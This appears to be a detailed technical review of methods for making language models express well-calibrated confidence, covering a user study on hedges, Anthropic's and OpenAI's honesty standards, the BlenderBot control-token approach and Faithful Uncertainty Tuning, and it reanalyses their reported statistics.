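The user study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (September 2026) tested how much it matters which answers are hedged. Its 210 participants, split into five groups, judged recorded turns from the puzzle task. One group could see which piece the AI had placed, while the others had to rely on the conversation. People who read the AI's original messages without seeing the piece accepted 78% of the wrong choices and 79% of the correct ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong choices to 57%.

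The researchers then added hedges to the descriptions. Hedges placed only on wrong turns cut acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34% and hardly affected correct ones, but no real product could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which answers were wrong. In a more realistic version, the system hedged whenever the model spread its stated belief over many pieces. These hedges did worse:

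| Turns | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the system's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Correct, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Correct, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Overall, people accepted correct choices 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones with the perfectly placed hedges, 22 points more often with descriptions alone and 10 points more often with the system's own hedges. The difference between 37 and 10 was statistically significant, but the difference between 22 and 10 was not. The study shows that the system's hedges were worse than perfectly placed ones, but not that they were worse than none. The drop from 87% to 49% is based on only 13 turns.

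The likely reason is that the hedges were placed almost at random. Of the hedged turns, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all turns in the study. People took the hedges seriously, so the poorly placed ones led them to accept fewer correct answers. The participants judged recordings and had nothing at stake, so people working on a live task might check more carefully.

### Whether a confidence dial is honest

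A control that sets tone on request can make an answer sound certain even when the model has low confidence in it. Someone could ask for a confident version of OLMo2's reply about "Two of Us" and get "Bryan Elsley definitely directed it." The edit would pass any test of answer retention because the name would be unchanged, but readers would trust a low-confidence answer more.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". For ordinary answers, this rules out false doubt as well as false certainty. The standard is close to faithful calibration, although the same passage also calls for uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. The document treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as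 a breach of honesty.

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) focuses more on outcomes, which it ranks from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It says models should generally express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still described the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Both companies say their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

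The ranking implies a simple rule for when to hedge. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *h* the cost of hedging a right answer and *w* the benefit of hedging a wrong one. Hedging is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *w* is greater than *p* × *h*, which means when

*p* < *w* / (*h* + *w*).

If hedging a right answer does as much harm as hedging a wrong one does good, the model should hedge answers that are less than 50% likely to be right. If hedging a wrong answer matters nine times as much, as it might with a drug dose, the threshold rises to 90%. OpenAI only ranks the outcomes, so a developer would have to choose their values.

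By default, OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty with conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to give percentages only when asked. It also treats unnecessary hedges as faults in its examples. A model asked for the MD5 hash of "hello", which appears on many web pages, may state it from memory, and adding "If I remember correctly" to the right hash counts as a minor fault. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI recommends round numbers or ranges, such as "over 100 species" instead of 127. An editor working only on tone should not make that change, because it alters the content of the answer.

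The usual reply to the honesty objection is to tie the dial to an estimate of correctness or belief. The setting then controls the style of the hedges, and answers with lower estimates get stronger ones. On a brisk setting, the model might state an answer plainly at 0.95, add "probably" at 0.6 and call it a guess at 0.3. On a cautious setting, it could use longer hedges throughout, as long as an answer with a higher estimate never sounded less sure than one with a lower estimate. Users of either setting could still see which answers to doubt, although the puzzle study suggests that a poor estimate would mislead them.

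There is also a case for letting users choose how confident an answer sounds. Ulmer and colleagues argue for adapting hedges to each person, because people respond differently to the same hedge. For example, "possible" might mean 20% to one reader and 80% to another. And someone who asks for a speech without hedges knows why it sounds so sure. OpenAI's advice on uncertainty is a guideline, the weakest level of instruction in its system, which users and developers can override even through context. Askell and Carlsmith exempt performative assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views, such as the claims in a persuasive essay the user requested.

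This exemption covers the person who chose the setting, but not necessarily everyone who reads the result. A company could set its support chatbot to sound certain, and customers would have no way of knowing that the company had chosen the tone. A user could also forward a confident answer to a colleague who never saw the request. A tone setting that isn't tied to a confidence estimate seems defensible only when every likely reader knows about it. For other uses, a product could store the confidence estimate with each reply, so that someone who chose blunt answers, or was sent one, could still check how sure the model was.

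## Two-stage fine-tuning with a "same answer" control token

The "same answer" token comes from researchers at Facebook AI Research, who wanted BlenderBot to sound confident only when it was likely to be right. *Linguistic calibration through metacognition* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) described a first version, and *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke and colleagues, 2022) is the final one.

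In their system, BlenderBot writes a reply, a small extra model estimates the probability that the reply is correct, and a fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot rewrites the reply in a tone that fits the estimate. The copy takes two rounds of training because the first round teaches it to control tone but not to keep the answer the same.

### The chatbot, the questions and the labels

The researchers used the version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters because people had rated it the most engaging to talk to. A version with 9.4 billion parameters was better at answering questions, getting 8.5% of a validation set right compared with 5.0% for the smaller one. The recommended settings made every reply at least 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so BlenderBot had to add something after "I don't know", often a fact that nobody had asked for.

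The questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions that lists several accepted forms of each answer. BlenderBot had to answer them without looking anything up.

Human raters gave each reply one of three confidence labels: DK if it admitted not knowing, LO if it expressed uncertainty and HI if it answered confidently. A fourth label, OT, was for replies that ignored the question. The raters also judged correctness, and a reply that gave the right answer but added something false still counted as correct. All three raters agreed on correctness for 94.35% of replies, but on the confidence label for only 43.6%. Many replies began with something like "I don't know, but I know that", which fits both DK and LO. The researchers therefore combined the two labels when they reported how well the tone control worked.

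Training required labels for tens of thousands of replies, too many to rate by hand. To label correctness, a program searched each reply for any accepted form of the answer. It found 91% of the replies that people had marked correct, and 85% of the replies it selected were correct. To label tone, Mielke and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on 2,000 hand-labelled replies. The resulting classifier found 97% of the confident replies, and 90% of the replies it labelled confident were confident. It was much worse at separating the two kinds of doubt, and labelled as LO nearly two thirds of the replies that people had labelled DK.

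### The correctness predictor

The predictor reads BlenderBot's internal activations for the question and the reply, and outputs a probability that the reply is correct. It learned from BlenderBot's replies to 50,000 questions. On the test questions its expected calibration error was 0.018, so its probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average.

That is a small error, but a predictor that gave every answer a 4.8% chance of being right would also have a small error, without separating right answers from wrong ones. Negative log-likelihood is more informative here because it penalises high probabilities on wrong answers and low ones on right answers. The actual predictor scored 0.165, where lower is better. Giving every answer 4.8% would score about 0.19, a figure derived from the published accuracy but not given in the paper. The actual predictor had evidently learned something,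 but not much, about which answers were right.

A version that saw only the question had a lower calibration error (0.006) but a worse negative log-likelihood (0.180), which shows why calibration error is a poor guide. This version still did well enough for the researchers to suggest that a chatbot could choose its tone before deciding on an answer.

The predictor gave only 28 of the test answers a better than even chance of being correct. Its highest probability, 0.782, went to a reply that correctly said the pancreas produces insulin. It also gave 0.714 to the claim that Qatar would host the 2014 World Cup, which Brazil hosted.

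### Stage one: learning the tone

The first round of training follows a method from *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020), which compared three ways of making a chatbot reply in any of 217 styles, such as "curious" or "scholarly". Adding the name of the style to the input during fine-tuning worked best. People who chatted with the resulting model and then picked its style from five options were right 41.3% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a model trained without style names. Leaving the style name out of a quarter of the training examples made the model worse at matching styles, but it behaved more like an ordinary chatbot when no style was requested.

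In their examples, the style often changes the content of the chatbot's reply as well as its wording. When the question was about hobbies, the answer was volunteering at an animal shelter in the "open" style and writing poetry in the "scholarly" style. This hardly matters in small talk, since a chatbot has no real hobbies, but changing the answer to a trivia question is a serious fault.

Mielke and colleagues took 25,000 TriviaQA questions and BlenderBot's own replies to them. The classifier labelled the tone of each reply, and the researchers trained BlenderBot to produce that reply from the question and the matching control token. They mixed in BlenderBot's original training conversations to preserve the model's ability to chat.

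The researchers discarded every reply that was wrong or off-topic. BlenderBot was right about 5% of the time, so this must have left only about 1,200 of the 25,000 questions. On the test questions, about 146 of its correct replies sounded confident, 33 expressed uncertainty (LO) and only 4 admitted ignorance (DK). If the training questions were similar, the model had at most a few dozen correct DK replies to learn from. The researchers repeated the rarer examples to restore the usual mix of tones, but this added no new wordings. The small number of distinct DK replies may be one reason why the finished model often wrote the same sentence for DK and LO.

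### Stage two: holding the answer

The first-stage model often changed the answer, partly because its input didn't include the original reply, so the second stage adds it. The second stage also adds a second control token, SAME or DIFF, to indicate whether the target keeps the original answer.

The target in this round is the stage-one model's reply to the question and a confidence token. The researchers did not need to write any replies by hand, because the stage-one model had already produced some in the requested tones that happened to contain the right answer.

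The paper includes no training examples, but it describes them in enough detail to construct some. The original reply below is BlenderBot's answer to a test question, slightly shortened, and the stage-two target is invented.

| Part of the example | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which newspaper did Peter Parker work for? | Which newspaper did Peter Parker work for? |
| Original reply in the input | None | I think it was the Daily Bugle, but I'm not sure. |
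| Confidence token | LO | HI |
| Content token | None | SAME |
| Target | I think it was the Daily Bugle, but I'm not sure. | He worked for the Daily Bugle. |

To choose between SAME and DIFF, the researchers did not compare the two replies with each other. They checked each one against the accepted answers:

| Original reply | Stage-one model's reply | Content token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | SAME |
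| Correct | Wrong | DIFF |
| Wrong | Correct | DIFF |
| Wrong | Wrong | Example dropped |

If the stage-one model had replied "He worked for the New York Times", the example would carry the DIFF token and that wrong answer would be the training target. This teaches the model to associate that kind of change with DIFF. Users of the finished model set the token to SAME, which should steer it away from such changes.

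In 2020, an easy way to tell whether two answers matched was to check whether each was correct. Two correct answers to a trivia question usually agree, and a correct answer always differs from a wrong one. Two wrong answers may or may not match, since there are many ways to be wrong, so the researchers dropped those pairs.

### What the model never learned about wrong answers

As a result, wrong original answers appeared in training only with DIFF, where the target was a correct answer, and never with SAME. But about 95% of BlenderBot's answers to the test questions were wrong, so the finished model nearly always had to apply SAME to a kind of input it had not been trained to handle with that token.

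The model could fit every SAME example equally well by copying the answer from the original reply or by ignoring the original and giving the correct answer. These two rules produce the same answer when the original is correct but conflict when it is wrong. Copying is much easier for a model that knows so few answers, so it probably learned mostly to copy, but the training didn't require it to.

In one published example, the question asked for the only British medal winner at the 2010 Winter Olympics. BlenderBot named Michael Phelps, the American swimmer, and added that he came from Birmingham, England. The finished model named Phelps whichever confidence token it received. With HI, it repeated the original reply word for word. With DK or LO, it dropped the claim about Birmingham and contradicted itself, first saying "I'm not sure" and then saying that it did know Phelps had won.

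Asked "What type of animal is a frogmouth?", BlenderBot replied that frogmouths were a type of "amphisbaenia" that lived in fresh water. Amphisbaenians are burrowing reptiles, most of them legless, while a frogmouth is a bird. The complete system rewrote this as "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish." The doubtful tone is an improvement because the answer is wrong, but the edit also replaced one wrong animal with another. A check of correctness alone would not detect that change.

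Mielke and colleagues chose the frogmouth reply as an example of the system expressing doubt where it should. In their other example of this kind, BlenderBot had called a garron, a type of small horse, a lizard. The rewritten reply keeps that answer as a guess, but adds that Garron is a town in France. Training did little to discourage such additions, because a reply with the right answer and a false extra fact counted as correct and could serve as a SAME target.

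In a third example, BlenderBot gave no answer to keep. Asked how many von Trapp children were in *The Sound of Music*, it said it was not sure and then discussed the novel it gave as the film's source. The finished model answered eight with all three confidence tokens, but the correct number is seven. With HI, it also listed Johnny Depp among the children.

### Tone control and answer retention

The finished model's tone closely followed the control token. People judged 96.27% of its replies confident when it received the HI token, while 98.79% of replies with DK and 99.12% with LO did not sound confident. The second round of training did little harm to ordinary conversation. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by less than one point on BlenderBot's original chat data.

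Of the questions that BlenderBot had originally answered correctly, the finished model still answered 88.46% correctly when told to sound confident, compared with 56.81% for the stage-one model. This ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what it contributes, is the main evidence that the second stage works.

The two percentages may not be directly comparable. Human raters judged the original BlenderBot and the finished model, but not the stage-one model. The paper does not report how the researchers scored the stage-one model's retention, though they probably used the automatic search for accepted answers. The two figures also probably come from different sets of replies. About 182 of the original answers in the final test were correct, and 161 out of 182 rounds to 88.46%, but no whole number out of 182 gives 56.81%.

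Even so, scoring errors could explain only part of the gap of 32 percentage points, because the automatic search missed about 9% of correct replies. Chance can't explain the gap either, because with 182 answers a standard 95% interval around 88.46% runs from about 83% to 92%.

It is harder to tell which part of stage two caused the improvement, because it added the original reply, the SAME and DIFF tokens, and more training all at once. The paper doesn't test a model that sees the original reply but lacks the SAME and DIFF tokens, and such a model might have done just as well. Most of the improvement may come from the simpler step of showing the model its original reply, rather than from the control tokens.

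The 88.46% figure also comes from the easier task of making replies sound confident. About 80% of BlenderBot's correct replies already did, so the model could keep most of those answers by returning the original text. Adding doubt to a confident, correct reply without losing the answer is harder, and the paper reports no retention figure for LO or DK. The researchers collected human labels for all three tokens and released their data, so it should be possible to calculate one.

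### The complete system

In the complete system, the correctness predictor's output determines the confidence token. To set the probability cut-offs between tokens, the researchers tried values in steps of 0.025 on 1,000 questions, which they excluded from the final test. They kept the cut-offs that made the confident replies most accurate. The resulting system used HI when the predicted probability was above 0.375 and LO otherwise, so it never used DK.

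Human raters judged the results on the remaining 3,793 questions. The paper also reports how the finished model did when it received the same token for every question:

| System | Replies that sounded confident | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 28.0% | 13.7% |
| Always DK | 0.8% | 19.4% |
| Always LO | 0.7% | 22.2% |
| Always HI | 96.5% | 7.9% |
| Token chosen by the predictor | 1.9% | 38.9% |

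Correctness among confident replies rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, though most were still wrong. The predictor helped, because requesting doubt everywhere ("always LO") raised correctness among the few remaining confident replies to only 22.2%.

The improvement came from sounding confident much less often. The original BlenderBot gave 1,062 confident replies, of which about 146 were correct. The complete system gave only 72, of which 28 (38.9%) were correct. With so few replies, that percentage is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 50%. The share of correct replies that sounded confident also fell, from about four in five to about one in seven. The cut-offs made this drop likely, because the researchers chose them to maximise accuracy among confident replies and put no value on stating a correct answer confidently.

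Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. This fits the system's aim of changing only the tone, but other labels show that the content also shifted. In the 2020 version, raters put about 74% of BlenderBot's original replies in a category for absurd or unrelated statements and replies with no answer. After the edit, this fell to about 69%, while the share of replies with a plausible but wrong answer rose from about 20% to 26%. The edit must therefore have changed the content of at least one reply in twenty enough to move it into a different category.

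As another measure of stability, Mielke and colleagues report that the complete system returned 61.65% of BlenderBot's confident, correct replies word for word. This is difficult to reconcile with their other results. If about 146 replies were confident and correct, about 90 of them came back unchanged and should still sound confident. But only 60 of all 1,062 confident replies still sounded confident after the system processed them. The 61.65% figure probably describes the finished model with HI requested every time. If so, it supports the suspicion that much of the 88.46% retention came from copying.

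### How many answers changed

When every request was for HI, net accuracy rose significantly, from 4.8% to 7.7%. Changing only the tone would not have affected accuracy, so some of the answers themselves must have changed. The paper does not calculate how many, but its accuracy figures and retention rate together give a minimum.

For every 1,000 questions, BlenderBot originally answered 48 correctly, and about 42 of those (88.46%) stayed correct. After the edit, 77 answers were correct in total, so about 35 of those must have been wrong before.

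| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before (48) | 42 | 6 |
| Wrong before (952) | 35 | 917 |

At least 41 answers in 1,000 therefore changed, 6 for the worse and 35 for the better. Nearly half of the 77 correct answers were not in the original replies.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because the table doesn't show how many of the 917 replies that were wrong both times changed from one wrong answer to another, as the frogmouth reply did. If the model changed wrong answers as often as it lost correct ones, about 110 of the 952 wrong answers would have changed, for a total of about 116. Wrong answers may well change more often than that, because the model was never trained to keep them.

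In many of the 35 gains, the original reply probably contained no answer to replace. Nearly all of BlenderBot's doubtful replies were classed as absurd, unrelated or missing answers, and they often changed the subject, as the reply about the von Trapp children did. Asking for confidence made the model commit to an answer, which was sometimes right. A user might welcome that, but it is a new answer rather than a more confident version of an old one. A fair measure of the edit would count such replies separately from those that already contained an answer.

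### What this leaves open for current models

The design showed that a chatbot of its time could learn near-complete control of its tone from automatically labelled examples, and that it lost far fewer correct answers after a second round of training in which it saw its original reply. Later systems, such as those in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* and by Liu and colleagues, still estimate correctness first and adjust the wording afterwards, but they give the finished text and a selection of hedges to a separate rewriting model.

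But BlenderBot's 4.8% accuracy on TriviaQA is far below what even small models now achieve. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before any extra training, the models answered 52.3% to 74.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory. The same models got only 2.2% to 5.7% on SimpleQA, so BlenderBot's accuracy is still realistic for a small model on hard questions. Large models do much better on hard questions too. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, another test of short factual answers from memory.

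With HI requested, BlenderBot lost 11.5% of its correct answers and corrected about 3.6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a stronger model that starts at 75% accuracy would fall to about 67%, because out of every 1,000 answers, about 87 correct ones would become wrong and only 9 wrong ones would become correct. Accuracy would rise only for models that start below about 24%. The rates would surely differ in a current model, but BlenderBot's small gain in accuracy is no evidence that the method is safe for a model that is usually right.

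There are also reasons to expect a stronger model to do better. If it answers 75% of the 25,000 training questions correctly, it has nearly 19,000 correct replies to learn from instead of about 1,200. It should produce many more pairs in which both replies are correct, and fewer in which both are wrong, so the researchers would drop less of the data. In use, its original answer would also be correct much more often, which is the case the SAME token prepares it for. The BlenderBot results don't show whether retention would then reach 95% or 99%.

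The gap in training on wrong answers would remain, and it may matter more with a current model. BlenderBot's mistakes were often absurd. Few people would believe its claim that Michael Phelps won a medal at the Winter Olympics, for example. A current model's mistakes tend to be plausible, so if asking for a different tone also replaces one mistake with another, a user comparing the two versions can't easily tell that both are wrong.

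A team repeating the method today could fix this part of the design by using a language model to judge whether two replies give the same answer, as Eikema and colleagues did. The content token would then no longer have to depend on correctness. Pairs with the same wrong answer could carry the SAME token, and pairs with different wrong answers could carry DIFF. SAME would then appear with wrong originals as well as correct ones, and "copy the answer" would be the only rule that fitted all the examples. Training another version with the original reply but no content token would show whether the token helps.

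Longer replies would need more than a single control token. A TriviaQA question has one answer, so one token can mark whether it changed. A current chatbot may make ten claims in a reply, and a rewrite could keep nine and alter the tenth. Labelling that rewrite SAME would teach the model that SAME allows such changes, while labelling it DIFF would lose the nine preserved claims as training examples for SAME.

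## Training on hedged copies of the model's own answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (Eikema and colleagues, October 2025) trains a model on its own answers with hedges added, so no example shows an answer changing. The BlenderBot system needed a SAME token because some of its training targets changed the original reply's answer. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also puts wrong answers through the same process as right ones, which closes a gap in Mielke and colleagues' training data.

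### Building the examples

The method builds each training example in five steps:

1. Sample a reply to a question from the model. The sampling is plain and random, so each answer comes up as often as the model favours it.
2. Split the reply into separate assertions.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each assertion from how many of its other samples contradict it.
4. Look up the hedge that matches that confidence.
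5. Rewrite the reply with the hedge in it.

Eikema and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of difficult questions such as who directed a film or where someone was born. They skipped the second step because at least 98% of the replies made only one assertion.

The paper illustrates the idea with the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" Suppose the model blames Elmo in five samples, Grover in three and Oscar in two (the counts are invented). The method can weave the hedge into the sentence or append it as a second one:

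| Answer | Samples | Confidence | Woven hedge | Appended hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmo | 5 | 4/9 = 0.44 | It is possible that Elmo pushed Big Bird. | Elmo pushed Big Bird. It is possible. |
| Grover | 3 | 2/9 = 0.22 | It is unlikely that Grover pushed Big Bird. | Grover pushed Big Bird. It is unlikely. |
| Oscar | 2 | 1/9 = 0.11 | It is almost impossible that Oscar pushed Big Bird. | Oscar pushed Big Bird. It is almost impossible. |

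The confidences are in ninths because the method compares each reply with the other nine. All ten hedged replies become training examples, so the model sees Elmo five times, Grover three times and Oscar twice. It has to learn a separate hedge for each answer rather than one for the whole question. Once trained, it writes the hedge without needing the extra samples.

The trained model's stated confidence is roughly right but not very consistent. In different samples about the film "Anything Else", the trained OLMo2 13B said Woody Allen was certainly, very likely or quite likely the director. It also named "the Hartman Genus" as the director, but called that almost impossible.

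### Why the answers should stay the same

Elmo accounts for half of the replies in the table both before and after hedging. The proof in the paper's appendix shows why any edit that preserves content leaves each answer's share unchanged. The probability of a hedged reply is the total probability of all the originals that turn into it, which is called a pushforward. The chance that a hedged reply gives answer *a* is therefore the total probability of the originals with *n*(*f*(*y*)) = *a*. Since hedging doesn't change the answer, these are the originals with *n*(*y*) = *a*, so *a* is equally likely before and after hedging.

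The argument has two conditions. The first is that the rewriter never alters an assertion, and only the appended version guarantees this. For the woven version, Eikema and colleagues used another language model, Mistral 12B, and they do not report how often it changed an answer.

The other condition is that the fine-tuned model reproduces the training data exactly. Fine-tuning reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. No real training run gets it to zero, and the proof doesn't cover cases where some mismatch remains.

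Eikema and colleagues may also have weakened the guarantee when they balanced the training examples across ten bands of confidence. If they kept a larger share of the examples from some bands than from others, the answers in the training data no longer had their original proportions. In the Big Bird example, halving the number of Elmo replies would make Grover the most common answer.

Even if the model copies the distribution perfectly, a user may see a different answer. Eikema and colleagues ran most of their tests with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Suppose four samples out of ten blame Elmo and the other six each blame somebody different. The method labels Elmo "somewhat doubtful" and the other six "impossible". With woven hedges, 60% of the training replies then begin "It is impossible that". A model that had learned this perfectly would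 start with those words and then name one of the six, although Elmo is still its most common answer. With appended hedges, the model would still choose Elmo, because it names somebody before it writes the hedge.

This may be one reason the woven version labelled 33.9% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and only 1.8% "certain", while the appended version labelled 27.5% "impossible" and 7.9% "certain". It may also help explain why the name changed from Bruce Beresford to Bryan Elsley in the reply about "Two of Us".

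### Scoring the hedges

Eikema and colleagues measure faithful calibration with a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which Yona and colleagues introduced. For a single reply, the score is

*F* = 1 − average of |*D*(*a*) − *C*(*a*)|,

where *D*(*a*) is how confident assertion *a* sounds and *C*(*a*) is the model's intrinsic confidence in it. To score a whole test, researchers sort the replies into ten equal bands of intrinsic confidence, average *F* within each band, and then average the ten results. Each band therefore counts equally, even if most of the replies fall into one or two of them.

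A perfect cMFG score is 1, and the papers that use the metric describe 0.5 as the score for hedges unrelated to confidence. A model that never hedges also gets 0.5, because that is the average across confidence bands when a flat statement scores 0.05 in the middle of the lowest band and 0.95 in the middle of the highest. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

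| Model and test | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, woven | Trained, appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 13B, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| OLMo2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2 7B, PopQA | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Tülu 3 8B, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Training beat prompting in every case except the appended version of Tülu 3, where it matched prompting. The gains carried over to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, although all the training questions came from PopQA.

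However, 0.5 is too low a baseline for a model that hedges. If a model called every answer "possible" and the judge scored that as 0.5, its average error across the ten bands would be 0.25. Its cMFG would be 0.75, higher than the appended version's 0.73, even though its hedges would give readers no information.

A fairer baseline uses the same mix of hedges as the trained model but assigns them to answers at random. Based on the published share of each hedge, this baseline would score about 0.64 for either version of OLMo2 13B on PopQA. Both versions scored higher, so their hedges follow the model's confidence, but their gain over this baseline is smaller than their rise from 0.52.

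The score's bias toward middling confidence also affects the comparison with a version that Eikema and colleagues trained to give its confidence as a number. That version had the highest PopQA score, 0.81, but never gave an answer a confidence above 0.8.

Liu and colleagues propose a variant, cMFG*, for models whose confidence covers only part of the scale, leaving some of the ten bands empty. It divides the replies into groups of equal size and weights each group by the range of confidence it covers. GPT-5 scores 0.51 on the old measure and 0.61 on the new one, so scores on the two measures are not interchangeable. The variant still rewards middling hedges, because it uses the same *F* for each reply.

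### Woven or appended hedges

The woven version scored higher in every comparison. Eikema and colleagues suggest that hedges are easier to learn when they fit naturally into the sentence. On PopQA, 196 of the appended version's 932 replies had an *F* below 0.5, compared with 50 for the woven version.

The scoring may account for some of this difference. About 72% of those 196 replies used "impossible" or "almost impossible", which are hard to score when they follow a flat assertion. GPT-5 did the scoring. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' own on 100 replies, but all 100 came from the woven version.

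The woven version had a different weakness. It scored worse than the untrained model on 94 questions, with the largest drops where the model had high intrinsic confidence. It had learned to say "very likely" about some answers it could have stated plainly.

Woven hedges read better than appended ones, but they are still repetitive. Liu and colleagues had a second model add the hedges instead. Three graduate students compared those replies with replies from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, without knowing which method had produced which. They found the second model's replies more natural 98% of the time, counting ties as half. Nearly every example from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning published in that study begins with "It is" followed by a hedge.

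Some replies hedge an admission of ignorance instead of an answer. Asked who produced the film "Compliance", the trained Llama 3.1 8B wrote, "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." The method probably causes this. If it doesn't filter out non-answers, it treats "I don't know" as an assertion and gives it high confidence because no other sample contradicts it. A team could avoid this by removing non-answers before the fourth step.

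Appending a hedge is safer for preserving the answer, partly because the model states its answer before choosing the hedge. Hedges woven into the sentence are better for a product whose output people will read, as long as someone checks the rewritten training examples for changed answers.

### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy fell slightly in all six comparisons between the trained OLMo2 13B and the original with an ordinary prompt:

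| Version of OLMo2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original, prompt asking for hedges | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Trained, woven hedges | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained, appended hedges | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Eikema and colleagues reported a loss of 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Chance could explain the smallest drops, since each test had 932 questions, but it is less likely to explain why all six results fell.

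The loss is larger, up to 6.9 points, when compared with the original model asked to hedge. But the scoring may have favoured that prompt, because a reply counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. A longer reply that mentioned two people therefore had two chances to be right. A right answer also counted if the model called it "impossible".

These are net accuracy figures, and the paper doesn't report how often the model kept the same answer. It does compare the distributions of answers, which also detects switches from one wrong answer to another.

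### Measuring the shift in answers

Semantic distribution shift is how far the probabilities of a model's different answers move after training, ignoring wording. Eikema and colleagues measure it with total variation distance:

TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ × sum over all answers *a* of |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|.

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. Suppose training changes the Big Bird answers like this:

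| Answer | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmo | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Grover | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Oscar | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The differences add up to 0.20, so the distance is 0.10, which means a tenth of the probability has moved from one answer to another.

The total variation distance also indicates how exact the fine-tuning has to be. By Pinsker's inequality, it can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence. If training left a KL divergence of 0.02 (using natural logarithms), the distribution of answers could differ from that in the training data by at most 0.10.

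For each PopQA question, Eikema and colleagues drew 20 replies from each of two versions of OLMo2 13B, grouped replies that gave the same answer, and calculated the distance between the two sets. They also compared two sets of 20 replies from the original model, because random sampling produces some distance even between sets from the same model. They published the distances as a plot and concluded that training shifted the answers very little. Training with appended hedges shifted the answers less than prompting the original model to hedge.

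But with only 20 samples, this test can miss a sizeable shift. For the Big Bird probabilities, two sets of 20 replies from an unchanged model would differ by about 0.17 on average. The shift in the table would raise that average to about 0.19, so training could move a tenth of the probability on every question and add only about 0.02 to the measured distance. The results make a large shift unlikely, but they are as consistent with a moderate shift as with no shift.

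### A replication with larger losses

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the method on four other models as a comparison for their own. They used the published code, repeated the main experiments to check that it worked, and tuned the training settings for each model. Accuracy and cMFG* are averages over ten test sets:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | cMFG* before | cMFG* after |
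|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Two models kept their accuracy and two lost 17 points, far more than any loss in the original paper.

The tasks could explain part of this. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions and asked for one-sentence answers. The replication's ten test sets include competition mathematics, multiple-choice science and spotting false statements in other replies, with up to 256 tokens allowed per answer. A model trained on one-sentence factual answers may stop writing out its working, which would do little harm on short factual questions but a lot in mathematics. Accuracy for each test set would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the average. However, Qwen3-4B lost no accuracy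 on the same tests.

The choice of model probably matters more. Liu and colleagues used a newer edition of Qwen3-4B, while the 8B and 1.7B models came from the original release, which can reason at length before answering. The researchers turned that mode off. Another result in their paper suggests that Qwen3-8B loses accuracy easily when fine-tuned. Before applying their own method, they fine-tuned each model on 1,800 of its own replies to teach it a format with numerical confidence scores. This lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.45, but Llama's only from 0.31 to 0.30. Fine-tuning itself, rather than the hedges, could therefore account for more than half of Qwen3-8B's 17-point loss.

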